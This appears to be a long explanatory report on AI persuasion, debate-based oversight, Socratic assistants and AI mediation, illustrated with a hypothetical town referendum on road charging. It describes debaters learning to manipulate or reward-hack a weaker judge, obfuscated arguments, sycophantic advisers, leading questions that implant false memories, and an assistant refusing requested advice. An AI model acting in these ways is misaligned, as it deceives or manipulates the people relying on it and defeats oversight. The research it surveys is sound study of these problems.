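The improvement in the last row looks large partly because those judges started out doing worse than chance. Their 58 per cent accuracy is only a little better than the 50 per cent they would have got by tossing a coin. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right 88 per cent of the time, even though the models used there were far less capable than Claude. The questions were different, so we can't be sure why Claude's judges did worse. One likely reason is that Claude had no story to quote from, which left its judges with less to check.

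Carro and colleagues also combined several people's answers after a debate. When they gave more weight to confident people's answers, the groups chose correctly 65 per cent of the time. Letting people discuss the debate beforehand did not improve accuracy.

### When nobody can find the mistake

In the prime-number game, the opponent has to know which half of the range contains the error. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported in 2020 that this requirement was a serious weakness. In tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

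Suppose the AI that supports the charge presents a traffic forecast built on 100 assumptions. Its opponent knows that the forecasting method has failed badly in other towns, but can't work out which assumption is wrong and can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound forecast, so the resident can't tell whether the opponent is honest.

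AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that this is unfair to the honest side because making such an argument takes little computing, while exposing it can take an impossible amount. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) had already dropped the unrealistic assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, and described debates that the honest side can win with limited computing. But the problem remains for arguments that debaters break down into smaller and smaller claims.

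*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution by giving the opponent an easier job. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each step is true, rather than find the false step. The prover then chooses a step and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

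Suppose a forecast rests on 100 assumptions, one of which is usually false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each assumption a 99 per cent chance of being true. The prover can challenge one of these estimates, but on average it gains nothing, just as it would from betting £99 to win £1 on something that happens 99 times in 100. The judge can also use the estimates to see how little to rely on the forecast. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

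The mathematical guarantee holds only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. This forecast wouldn't meet that condition, because raising each estimate from 99 to 99.9 per cent would raise the final figure from 37 to 90 per cent. The method is also meant for training AIs, and few voters would want to read 100 probabilities.

The resident may be able to recognise an obfuscated argument by how the debate goes. If every objection leads to a longer explanation with more assumptions, and the AIs never reach a point she could check, she has learned little about who is right.

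### Opponents that are too weak or too similar

A debate protects the judge only if the correct side argues well enough. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues also found that weak arguments from the correct side were the most common cause of mistakes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar condition for AI judges on coding and logic problems. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. Debate helped in the three pairings of models that met this condition, but not in the other two, where the judge checked far less once a critic joined. The resident might likewise stop doing the sums herself once a second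 AI is there to do them.

A town could detect a mismatch between the AIs by having them swap sides. If the same AI usually wins whichever side it takes, its victory is little evidence for or against the charge.

Most of the experiments used two copies of the same model, which makes the sides equal in skill. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. If both wrongly believe that the council owns the local buses, neither will correct the other. The resident will probably take the point as settled, since an opponent would normally attack a false claim. Models from different companies would help only partly, because their errors overlap too. The town could reduce the risk by listing the claims both AIs accept and asking its transport planners to check them.

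### Judges who reward the wrong things

The judge can also fail. Michael and colleagues looked for causes in the roughly two dozen human debates that judges got wrong, and often found more than one:

- The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side (38 per cent).
- The dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition (29 per cent).
- The judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other (25 per cent).
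- The judge relied on superficial features of how the honest debater argued (13 per cent), or on rhetoric and style (8 per cent).

An AI that learns by debating will tend to exploit such weaknesses if that helps it win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker AI as the judge and concluded that the debaters would learn to manipulate it unless they were restricted. Word limits of up to 150 prevented this, but a short reply may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

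Word limits also make a debate short enough to follow. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words for a whole debate, about the length of three replies from the AI that beat human persuaders. If two such AIs each made 37 claims, the resident would have 74 to check.

The town could test how much style matters by having an editor rewrite one side's arguments in duller prose and giving each version to a different group of people. If many more people reject the dull version than the original, readers are partly judging the writing.

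### Settled questions and questions of value

Merely adding an opponent can do harm when a question is settled. Journalists call it false balance when a report gives equal space to two sides with unequal evidence. Irving and colleagues partly guarded against this by letting both AIs choose the same answer. The experiments with people instead assigned the AIs opposite sides, so one always had to defend something false.

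False balance shows up when judges who would have done well alone do worse after a debate. Carro and colleagues found this with Gemma, a small AI model whose accuracy as a judge fell from 72 to 48 per cent. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, some people gave up correct beliefs about COVID-19 after hearing the opposite case, even though they had also just heard the case for those beliefs.

The second AI should therefore be able to concede points. If every earlier charge has raised money, it could say so and argue about the side streets instead. An AI working for the No campaign has little reason to do this, so the town might need independent reviewers to say which facts are not seriously disputed.

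All the experiments with people used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count how often judges were right. Nobody can do that with a question like whether it is fair to make drivers pay. Michael and colleagues caution that debate may work differently on political and ethical issues, and the researchers who trained AIs by debate say the same about value judgments.

Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, a test that doesn't need a correct answer. Suppose the resident rates the fairness of the charge at 62 after one AI speaks, 45 after the other replies, then 61, then 46. She is simply agreeing with whoever spoke last, and the debate is not helping her decide. If her rating settles, she may have worked out what matters most to her, or she may just be tired.

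Debate can still help here, because disputes about fairness often include disagreements about facts. An opposing AI can point out that nurses on night shifts would pay the charge while shoppers from wealthier suburbs would not. The resident can then decide for herself how much that matters.

### One AI that presents both sides

The town could replace the debate with a single AI that sets out the best case for the charge and the best case against it. This would be quicker to read. The AI could also state when one side has much better evidence on a particular point, which an AI assigned to argue the other side would rarely do.

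A single assistant can be useful even if it makes mistakes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable AI did much better on hard questions than they did alone, and better than the AI did alone, although that AI was not advocating for a campaign.

With a single AI, nobody in the conversation looks for its errors. None of the debate experiments tested an AI that presents both sides, but Kenton and colleagues tested something close to it, a single AI arguing for the answer it would have given itself. The AI judges were about as convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opposing AI made the judges much better at noticing wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

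Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the first AI is wrong. On tasks without an article, Kenton and colleagues' consultant chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, so someone who always followed it would get 84 questions out of 100 right. If an opposing AI led her to reject eight of the 16 wrong answers but also more than eight of the 84 right ones, she would do worse than if she had simply followed the consultant.

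So the resident gains little from a second AI that argues the other side if her first AI is already impartial and very accurate. She gains more if a campaign chose the first AI's side, since that side may be wrong about as often as it is right. The town would also have to trust whoever wrote the AI's instructions, because a reader would have trouble noticing a slightly weaker case against the charge.

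### An adviser that answers the persuader

The resident could instead bring her own AI, which would read the campaign's messages and comment on them. If the campaign's AI told her that the charge would raise £20,000 a day and cut traffic by a fifth, her AI could point out that the two figures are inconsistent. It could also tell her when the campaign is right. Because it works for her, it could use private details, such as her sister's night shifts, without giving them to either campaign.

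The evidence suggests an adviser wouldn't need to hold a full debate. In the 2026 experiments with coding and logic problems, a single independent critique gave AI judges most of the benefit of debate, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. People may need more rounds than AI judges, since the human judges in Michael and colleagues' study sometimes went wrong by stopping too early.

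An adviser doesn't have to be very accurate to save the resident a lot of checking. Suppose that 6 of the campaign's 37 claims are false, and that the adviser questions 80 per cent of false claims and 20 per cent of true ones. It would question about five false claims and six true ones. At three minutes per claim, the resident could check those eleven in 33 minutes, while checking all 37 would take 111. Eleven claims chosen at random would include only about two of the false ones. But if she rejected all eleven questioned claims without checking them, she would throw out more true claims than false ones.

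The adviser may also become a persuader. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot before discussing an issue with another person. Those whose chatbot opposed their view trusted it less, but changed their opinions more than those who had talked to other kinds of chatbot. The researchers regard this as useful preparation for a discussion. The experiment also shows that the resident could distrust an AI that argues against her view and still move towards its position.

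An adviser can also fail by telling her what she wants to hear. Developers often train assistants on users' approval, and a user may approve more of an adviser that attacks the side she dislikes. The town could test popular assistants by giving them the same list of true and false claims about the charge twice, once from a user who says she supports it and once from one who says she opposes it. A good adviser would object to the same claims both times.

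| Arrangement | What the resident gains | What she has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Full debate | An opponent with a motive to expose every omission | Two equally good AIs, and her own ability to pick the winner |
| One AI presenting both sides | A short overview that can say what is settled | The fairness of whoever wrote its instructions |
| Personal adviser | Objections that fit her situation, and a shorter list of claims to check | An accurate adviser that serves her and doesn't flatter her |

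A personal adviser looks like the best choice for a resident who has one she can trust, because it adds the least reading and can agree with the campaign. Debate is better if she can trust neither AI, because it relies on their opposing interests rather than on either one's loyalty.

### Choosing a winner and understanding the question

Irving and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go between two professionals. An amateur can't evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player. The resident could judge a debate about traffic models the same way. She would have the sign of expertise Goldman describes, one expert defeating another, but she would be relying on the contest instead of deciding for herself.

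The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a more ambitious goal, in which every answer people rely on is based on something a human fully understood, with little deference to the AI. A debate can achieve this for the bus money, because the resident can work out the £16,000 herself once the second AI mentions the drivers who will stay away.

It is less clear that debates usually produce this kind of understanding. In one part of their experiment, Carro and colleagues had people read a debate on one question and then answer a related one. If the debate had taught them about the subject, they should have done well on both. They got 58 per cent of the related questions right, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing. Confidence wasn't a reliable sign of understanding either, since a quarter of the people who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 after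 a debate were wrong.

Two superhuman advocates might also cancel each other out. If one raises the resident's support by 12 points and the other lowers it by 12, she ends up where she began. That protects her from a false argument but also prevents a true one from changing her mind. As with warnings, the town would have to check that a second AI moves people towards the truth and doesn't just keep them where they were.

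On most forecasts, a second AI would leave the resident relying on a contest between the two AIs instead of her own judgment, except where the argument reaches a point she can check. That can be reasonable if she knows how often such contests give the right answer. The town could publish that rate for each type of question, so she could trust a contest that is right 88 per cent of the time much more than one that is right 58 per cent of the time.

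Researchers could find out which of the two has happened by asking people after the debate which point decided their view, and then changing that point. Someone who turned against the charge because it would raise only £16,000 a day should reconsider if a new count shows that it would raise £25,000. But people who only picked the better debater wouldn't know whether the new figure mattered.

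## Replacing advocacy with questions

A town could also give the resident a Socratic assistant, an AI that asks questions to help her reason, makes no arguments of its own, and leaves the conclusion to her. The name comes from Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues questions people until they find problems in their own views.

Suppose the resident tells such an assistant that she is inclined to oppose the road charge. It asks why, and she says the charge would keep customers away from the high street. It then asks how most of those customers get there. She had assumed they drive, but realises she doesn't know. When it asks what would change her mind, she says she would reconsider if most shoppers came on foot or by bus. Finally it asks what she thinks now, and she decides to look for the council's survey of shoppers before making up her mind.

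The assistant has made no claims about road charging that she would need to check. It has also left the deliberation to her, as the respect standard requires.

### Scaffolds that make people think first

A reasoning scaffold gives people a structure for their thinking without a conversation. An argument map sets out the reasons for and against the charge and what each one depends on. A checklist lists what to consider. Some systems make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

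Designers usually fix a scaffold in advance, so journalists can examine it for bias before the vote. But a fixed scaffold, such as a checklist, can't respond to what the resident writes. It might remind her to think about shops without showing her that she had assumed everyone drives to them.

Researchers call measures that interrupt automatic agreement "cognitive forcing functions". According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these have reduced uncritical acceptance of AI recommendations more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But three such measures failed in a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

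The type of question in a scaffold also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that set out a plan before showing its draft. Some participants first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if one step changed, some did both and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI most, without adding to mental load. Yet participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a town shouldn't choose a scaffold by how helpful people think it is.

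### Asking instead of telling

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on questioning, in which 204 people judged whether statements were logically sound. An AI explained its assessment to some participants, phrased its explanation as a question for others, and gave the rest no feedback. People who got questions were better at recognising flawed statements than either other group. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that the questions made people keener to check other sources.

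That AI had already assessed the reasoning and turned its assessment into a question. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a question directed at a flaw helps people find it, but it doesn't show what happens when the AI directs its question at the wrong place.

Later results are mixed. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge 40 claims as true or false. Participants could request advice, which came in eight styles, and then revise their answers. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points, but Socratic questions did not detectably improve it. People revised their answers after 63 per cent of the Socratic questions, compared with 80 per cent of the direct answers.

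One of the claims was that Phil Knight created ASICS. The Socratic advice included a question about how Nike and ASICS were connected, which helps only a reader who already knows that Knight co-founded Nike. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that people kept their opinions when they couldn't answer such questions. A real assistant could have followed up with an easier question, but the researchers had written each piece of advice beforehand. They also used only five claims per style and describe the study as exploratory.

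Hints may work better than either questions or answers. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 participants at European universities studied an academic concept and solved a logic puzzle with one of four AI assistants. Participants who got guided hints learned the most, without a proportional rise in frustration, while those with a standard chatbot learned the least despite feeling they understood a lot. Another assistant took more mental effort to use but gave people the most accurate sense of how much they understood.

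Questions can also weaken beliefs. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) studied people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory between 6 and 9 out of 10. A chatbot asked for their reasons and then their reservations, without giving them any new facts. Their belief fell, but not detectably more or less than it did among people who reflected without a chatbot. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, because people chosen for their high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones when asked again.

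When people reflected on their doubts about claims unrelated to conspiracies, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, their belief in those claims fell about as much as their belief in conspiracies did. Meyer and colleagues warn that somebody could use the method to weaken true beliefs. If questioning weakens true and false beliefs equally, the resident's new doubts aren't evidence that she was wrong.

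An assistant that doesn't argue may at least avoid provoking people. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) compared chatbots that argued for an increase, argued for a decrease or stayed neutral. It reports that liberal participants became more entrenched against the chatbot's position in 32 of 62 cases when it argued for an increase, and in 11 of 46 when it argued for a decrease. None of the 68 cases with the neutral chatbot counted as entrenchment, but that is partly a matter of definition, since a neutral chatbot gives people no position to become entrenched against.

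Users disagree about whether they like being questioned. Participants in the experiment by Sabouri and colleagues ranked Socratic questions about as highly as direct answers, though some complained about having to deal with questions at all. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) found that teachers who were optimistic about AI preferred a Socratic chatbot, while more cautious teachers preferred one that answered in narrative form.

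### A Socratic assistant for moral questions

Questions seem especially suited to the part of the referendum that no forecast can settle, such as whether the charge is fair. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) propose an assistant for such moral decisions. They reject systems that people would simply obey. They also reject systems that derive a recommendation from the user's values, because the user stays too passive and may never question those values.

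In their proposal, the user speaks first and decides last. In between, the assistant would do six things:

- check her factual premises;
- ask what she means by unclear words;
- point out faulty logic;
- tell her how her view compares with ethical theories and common opinion;
- warn her if tiredness, hunger or noise might be affecting her judgement;
- advise her on how to carry out her decision.

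Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, adds that AI would have to strengthen people's capacity to decide for themselves in order to improve them morally more than human teaching does.

In 2023, the philosophers Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels developed the idea further by proposing to replace the single assistant with several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different moral tradition. The resident would then hear distinct points of view instead of one supposedly neutral questioner, which would be closer to a debate.

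The assistant probably could not be as free of values as Lara and Deckers want, either. It would prompt users to make their moral judgements consistent under one ultimate criterion. Yet Lara and Deckers argue in the same article that somebody who rejects consistency makes no logical error, so on their own account valuing it is a substantive judgement. Someone who cares about both fairness and overall welfare, with no formula for ranking them, would face more challenges from the assistant than someone with one simple principle.

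Their case for the assistant's influence is more worrying. They expect it to persuade people more than human advisers do, partly because users would trust it and feel the decision was their own. They conclude that "resisting the force of reason will be much more difficult", and they welcome this because they want people to act on their own moral judgements. But if the assistant's questions led to a wrong conclusion, the resident would find them just as hard to resist. They also suggest that people would trust an assistant more if its personality resembled theirs. That trust would make its questions more persuasive without making them better.

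### Questions that contain the answer

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of one with two-foot sides. The boy first suggests doubling the sides, which gives four times the area. He then suggests three-foot sides, which give nine square feet instead of eight. Once the boy admits he doesn't know, Socrates draws diagonals across the figure and asks about the square they form. The boy agrees, one step at a time, that this square has the right area. Socrates says he has taught the boy nothing and has only asked questions.

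That is hard to accept, because Socrates supplied the diagonals, the one idea the boy needed. But the boy could check that the new square contains four triangles of two square feet each, which makes eight. Leading questions can be good teaching if the listener can verify the conclusion. A series of questions could lead the resident to accept a traffic forecast just as smoothly, without giving her any way to verify it.

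In the invented exchange, the assistant asked her how shoppers reach the high street. That question tends to weaken the case against the charge, because if the answer surprises her, it will probably be that fewer of them drive than she thought. If the assistant had instead asked what she knew about delivery costs, she might have ended up more opposed. Both questions are fair, but the assistant influences which doubts she has by choosing between them.

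Other questions make assertions, such as Lara and Deckers' sample question "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" A question can also take a claim for granted. If the assistant asks why traffic fell in another city, the resident may look for reasons without asking whether it fell.

Misleading questions can change what people think they saw. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a study of witness interviews, found that such questions led to false memories in 21.6 per cent of responses when they came from a survey, 26.8 per cent when they came from a scripted chatbot, and 36.4 per cent when they came from a generative one. The generative chatbot could also tell witnesses that their answers were correct, so its larger effect may not come from the questions alone.

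Leading questions could be harder to notice than assertions, because a fact-checker has nothing to rate as true or false. If a campaign's AI had to keep to a published list of claims, the campaign could still use questions to suggest others. The resident might also defend a conclusion more firmly if she thought she had reached it herself.

There is little direct evidence on whether people notice when questions influence them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people changed their stance in 45 per cent of cases where the AI used probing questions and 50 per cent where it used logical appeals. They rated 31 per cent of the questions and 34 per cent of the appeals as persuasive. These figures give no sign that questions influenced people more covertly than arguments did, but the researchers classified the strategies the AI happened to use rather than assigning them at random.

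Current AI systems don't seem to rely on questions when they try to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that models told to be persuasive largely stopped using techniques that encourage reflection. Deep canvassing, which opens with questions, did poorly in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But a developer could train an AI to steer people by asking questions, and questions can serve a goal chosen in advance. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a Socratic dialogue, tested with 400 people, that was meant to make them more aware of the limits of their knowledge. That goal is benign, but a campaign could use the same method for a different one.

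### Finding out whether an assistant leads

A town could have the assistant question equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the charge. If both groups end up in the same place, the assistant may be steering them there. But reflection alone can weaken opinions on both sides, so the town should look at the direction of the change as well. These invented ratings show the difference:

| | Supporters | Opponents | Overall average |
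|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| After questions that weaken both views | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| After questions that lead towards the charge | 68 | 58 | 63 |

A shift in the average doesn't prove that the assistant led anyone, because both groups might have found a fact that favours the charge. The town would need to compare both groups with people who had the same facts and the same time to think, but no assistant.

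*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) uses a design that a town could adapt. British participants talked about feminism with an AI that had no assigned position, one that maintained feminism had gone too far, or one that maintained it had not gone far enough. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI. If people who talked to a supposedly neutral assistant ended up closer to one advocate's position than the control group did, the assistant would probably not be neutral in practice.

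Transcripts can provide further signs of leading:

- The assistant asks opponents of the charge for evidence more often than it asks supporters.
- Its questions take for granted claims that the listener hasn't accepted.
- It keeps questioning people who disagree with the charge but stops once they agree.

The effect of question order needs a separate experiment. If people who hear about pollution first usually end up in favour, and people who hear about night-shift workers first usually end up against, the order partly determines their view. The town could then randomise the order for each person so that it doesn't sway the whole electorate in the same direction.

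### When she needs an answer

In the experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, people spent about 18 seconds longer on each claim when they were asked Socratic questions than when they were given direct answers. Over the 37 claims in a typical conversation with the persuasive AI, that would add about eleven minutes. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often found the most effective measures against overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. A resident who gives up on the assistant may go back to the campaign's AI, which answers immediately.

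Refusing to answer can also do harm. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an assistant for personal decisions that told users it couldn't give advice, even when they asked for it. That is defensible if someone is deciding whether to change careers. But if the resident asks when the last bus leaves, an assistant that responds by asking why the time matters to her wastes her time.

The people who most need information are often the least able to work it out from questions. An AI may also be unable to correct someone's mistaken belief without presenting evidence. In *Just the facts*, an AI told to argue people out of conspiracy theories had no effect when it couldn't present counterevidence.

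The assistant should therefore answer factual questions directly, give its sources, and ask questions only about what the resident has to judge for herself. She should also be able to stop the questioning at any point and ask for a balanced summary instead. Each answer reintroduces claims she has to check or take on trust, but she will have chosen which ones she needs.

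## Judging the effect on democratic debate

A referendum binds people who never spoke to the AI, including opponents of the charge who lose the vote. Even if no voter the AI persuaded has a justified complaint, the losers can ask why they should accept the result.

Deliberative democrats hold that political decisions gain legitimacy from public reasoning among free and equal participants. On this view, the losing side should accept a decision if they had a fair chance to change their neighbours' minds. A superhuman AI persuader working for one side might take that chance away.

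### Reasoning among equals

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that legitimacy depends on the quality of the discussion before a vote, as Feofanov explains in *The Synthetic Public* (2026). Ideally, the participants are equal and influenced only by what he called the "unforced force of the better argument". In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle points out that this works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

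In 1989 the philosopher Joshua Cohen set out an ideal procedure that real institutions should try to mirror. It has four features:

- **Free:** no outside authority or prior commitment dictates the outcome.
- **Reasoned:** people support or criticise proposals by giving reasons.
- **Equal:** everyone has the same formal rights, and money and power don't affect anyone's chance to contribute.
- **Aimed at agreement:** people look for reasons that all could accept, and vote if they can't find any.

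The road-charging AI gives reasons and forces nobody. But its use conflicts with Cohen's procedure, because money may be the only reason the Yes campaign has it.

Jack Knight and James Johnson proposed in 1997 that deliberation needs equal opportunity of political influence. On their view, people need the resources and skills to make their case effectively, but they don't have to end up with equal influence, since a person whose argument is poor has no complaint if it persuades nobody.

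This suggests testing the referendum by asking how the vote would have gone if the two campaigns had swapped AIs. If the charge would have passed without the swap but failed with it, the difference between the AIs decided the vote.

### Skill in argument was never equally shared

Long before chatbots, critics said that deliberation favours articulate people. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders cited research showing that men and people with higher-status jobs tended to talk more and have more influence on American juries. She suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to argue for a common position. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in 1996 that deliberation rewards a calm, formal and assertive way of speaking that privileged people are more likely to learn. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and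 storytelling to count as well. *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation* (Hammond, 2025) describes a long-standing criticism that deliberative theory sets a rigid and exclusionary standard.

AI could reduce this inequality. Suppose a retired barrister and an office cleaner both want to address the council about the charge. The cleaner could dictate a few sentences and have a free AI turn them into a clear submission. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses using AI as a coach that asks people clarifying questions and helps them express their views. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, coached debaters moved opinions 5 points more than untrained people did. That gap matters less if everyone can use an AI that argues better than either group.

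The coach may also edit out what Young wanted to keep. It could turn the cleaner's account of waiting for a bus at five in the morning into a paragraph about "off-peak connectivity", which would sound more like the barrister but give the council less information. It could also use the rapport it builds with its user to manipulate her.

Helping people speak doesn't help them judge what they hear, either. In the election experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. If the same is true in the town, AI could make speakers more equal while increasing the influence of whoever reaches the least informed voters.

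### Whether an AI can take part in the debate

Unlike the AI, a neighbour who argues for the charge may have to pay it and has one vote on it. She might also change her mind if the resident raises a good objection.

An AI's arguments aren't bad just because it has no stake in them. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, observes that human persuaders are committed to their claims, or at least to looking committed, while an AI is committed to nothing. He also notes that people often lie because they have something to gain.

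More seriously, persuading the AI achieves nothing. Suppose the resident argues that the charge is unfair to nurses on night shifts, and the AI concedes the point. It can still tell the next resident that the charge is fair. Nobody in the campaign has changed their mind or even heard the objection. Deliberation is supposed to let each side change the other's mind, but here only the resident's view can change in a way that affects the vote.

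Leaflets and press officers have the same limitation, and nobody thinks they make a referendum illegitimate. It therefore seems best to treat the AI as an instrument of the campaign, much as McKenna treats it as a technology its operators use to persuade. The campaign is the participant in the debate, and it could make itself open to persuasion by publishing and answering the objections residents raised most often.

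Electoral law has already required AI systems running for office to have a human candidate on the ballot, so voters could at least hold a person responsible for what the AI told them. *Synthetic political actors* describes such attempts. In one mayoral race, a human stood as the legal proxy for an AI called VIC and won 327 votes. Another candidate, AI Steve, came last of eight with 179.

### Experiments during real elections

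Lin and colleagues tested AI persuaders on voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. As Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains, they randomly matched each participant with an AI that argued for one of two leading candidates. They told the AI to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them. The American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with it. The researchers also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

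| Vote | Participants | Shift on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| US president, Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2 to 3 points; almost 4 among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI |
| Canada, Carney or Poilievre | About 1,500 | Up to 10 points among opponents of the AI's candidate |
| Poland, Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | About 2,100 | Up to 10 points among opponents of the AI's candidate |
| Massachusetts, legalising psychedelics | About 500 | 10 points or more |

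David Rand, a senior author on the experiments, told AFP in a report carried by Vanguard that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. He added that stated intentions aren't votes. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of how much political advertising shifts vote choices.

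The Massachusetts result is the most relevant to the town because it also concerned a ballot measure. People may hold less firm views on an unfamiliar proposal than on Donald Trump. The effect the AI could have on a referendum depends on how many people talk to it. Suppose 20,000 residents vote and would otherwise split evenly. If 2,000 of them talk to the AI and one in ten of those switches from No to Yes, the charge passes by 51 per cent to 49. If only 400 talk to it, as in the West Virginia texting campaign, it passes by 50.2 to 49.8.

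The AIs that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every AI to stick to facts. According to Rand, this is because the models reflect their training data, in which right-leaning content tends to be less accurate. Giving both sides the same AI therefore doesn't guarantee that voters on both sides hear equally accurate arguments.

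The AI's methods are more encouraging for deliberative democrats. Lin and colleagues analysed 27 strategies it used and found that supplying factual information was one of the best predictors of success. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less persuasive. Habermas would want people to respond to evidence, but they also responded to evidence that was wrong.

### An AI that looks for common ground

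AI could also take part in public debate without arguing for a side. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator that they named the Habermas Machine. It helps a small group, usually of five, to agree on a written statement:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
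2. One AI model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predictions as if the group had held an election.
4. People rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine revises the statement, and people vote again.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. Tessler and colleagues tested the machine with 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, they compared it with human mediators in 75 groups and offered the mediators a bonus for every statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were trained for the task but were not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after criticism.

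The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's percentage from the majority's, so a group split four to one scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. One person joining the majority in one of every five groups would have the same effect, since going from a three-to-two split to four-to-one adds 40 points. Groups that only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, didn't move closer together.

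The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of each group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Still, opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that the views of different groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Nobody's view on Brexit changed much.

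Groups that moved in the same direction may have found the better argument separately, as Habermas would hope, or the same AI may have nudged them all. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and how people's opinions shifted, but the estimate was imprecise, so a modest influence remains possible. A mediator that shifts opinions by 15 points needs testing for bias as much as an advocate does.

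### What the mediator's critics object to

The most common objection is that the machine produces agreement without the discussion that is supposed to justify it, since participants never address one another. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine overemphasises agreement, confines participation to a private space and reduces people's part to writing and rating opinions. He also points out that an AI helped to set the agenda by drafting the questions, which the researchers then screened. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise argues that AI should strengthen the human side of deliberation.

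Another critic, Volpe, thinks the Habermas Machine is based on a misunderstanding of Habermas. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. Optimising for consensus may then conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking to one another.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a range of views, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This reply is stronger against the charge of forced consensus than against the charge that participants didn't talk to each other. They also concede that the machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. The machine selects statements by predicted approval, which is no better a sign of truth here than it was for the persuader.

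The machine may also repeat the inequality that Sanders and Young described. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who struggle to express themselves or don't write in standard English. If it gets the cleaner's preferences wrong, her vote in the simulated election will be wrong too.

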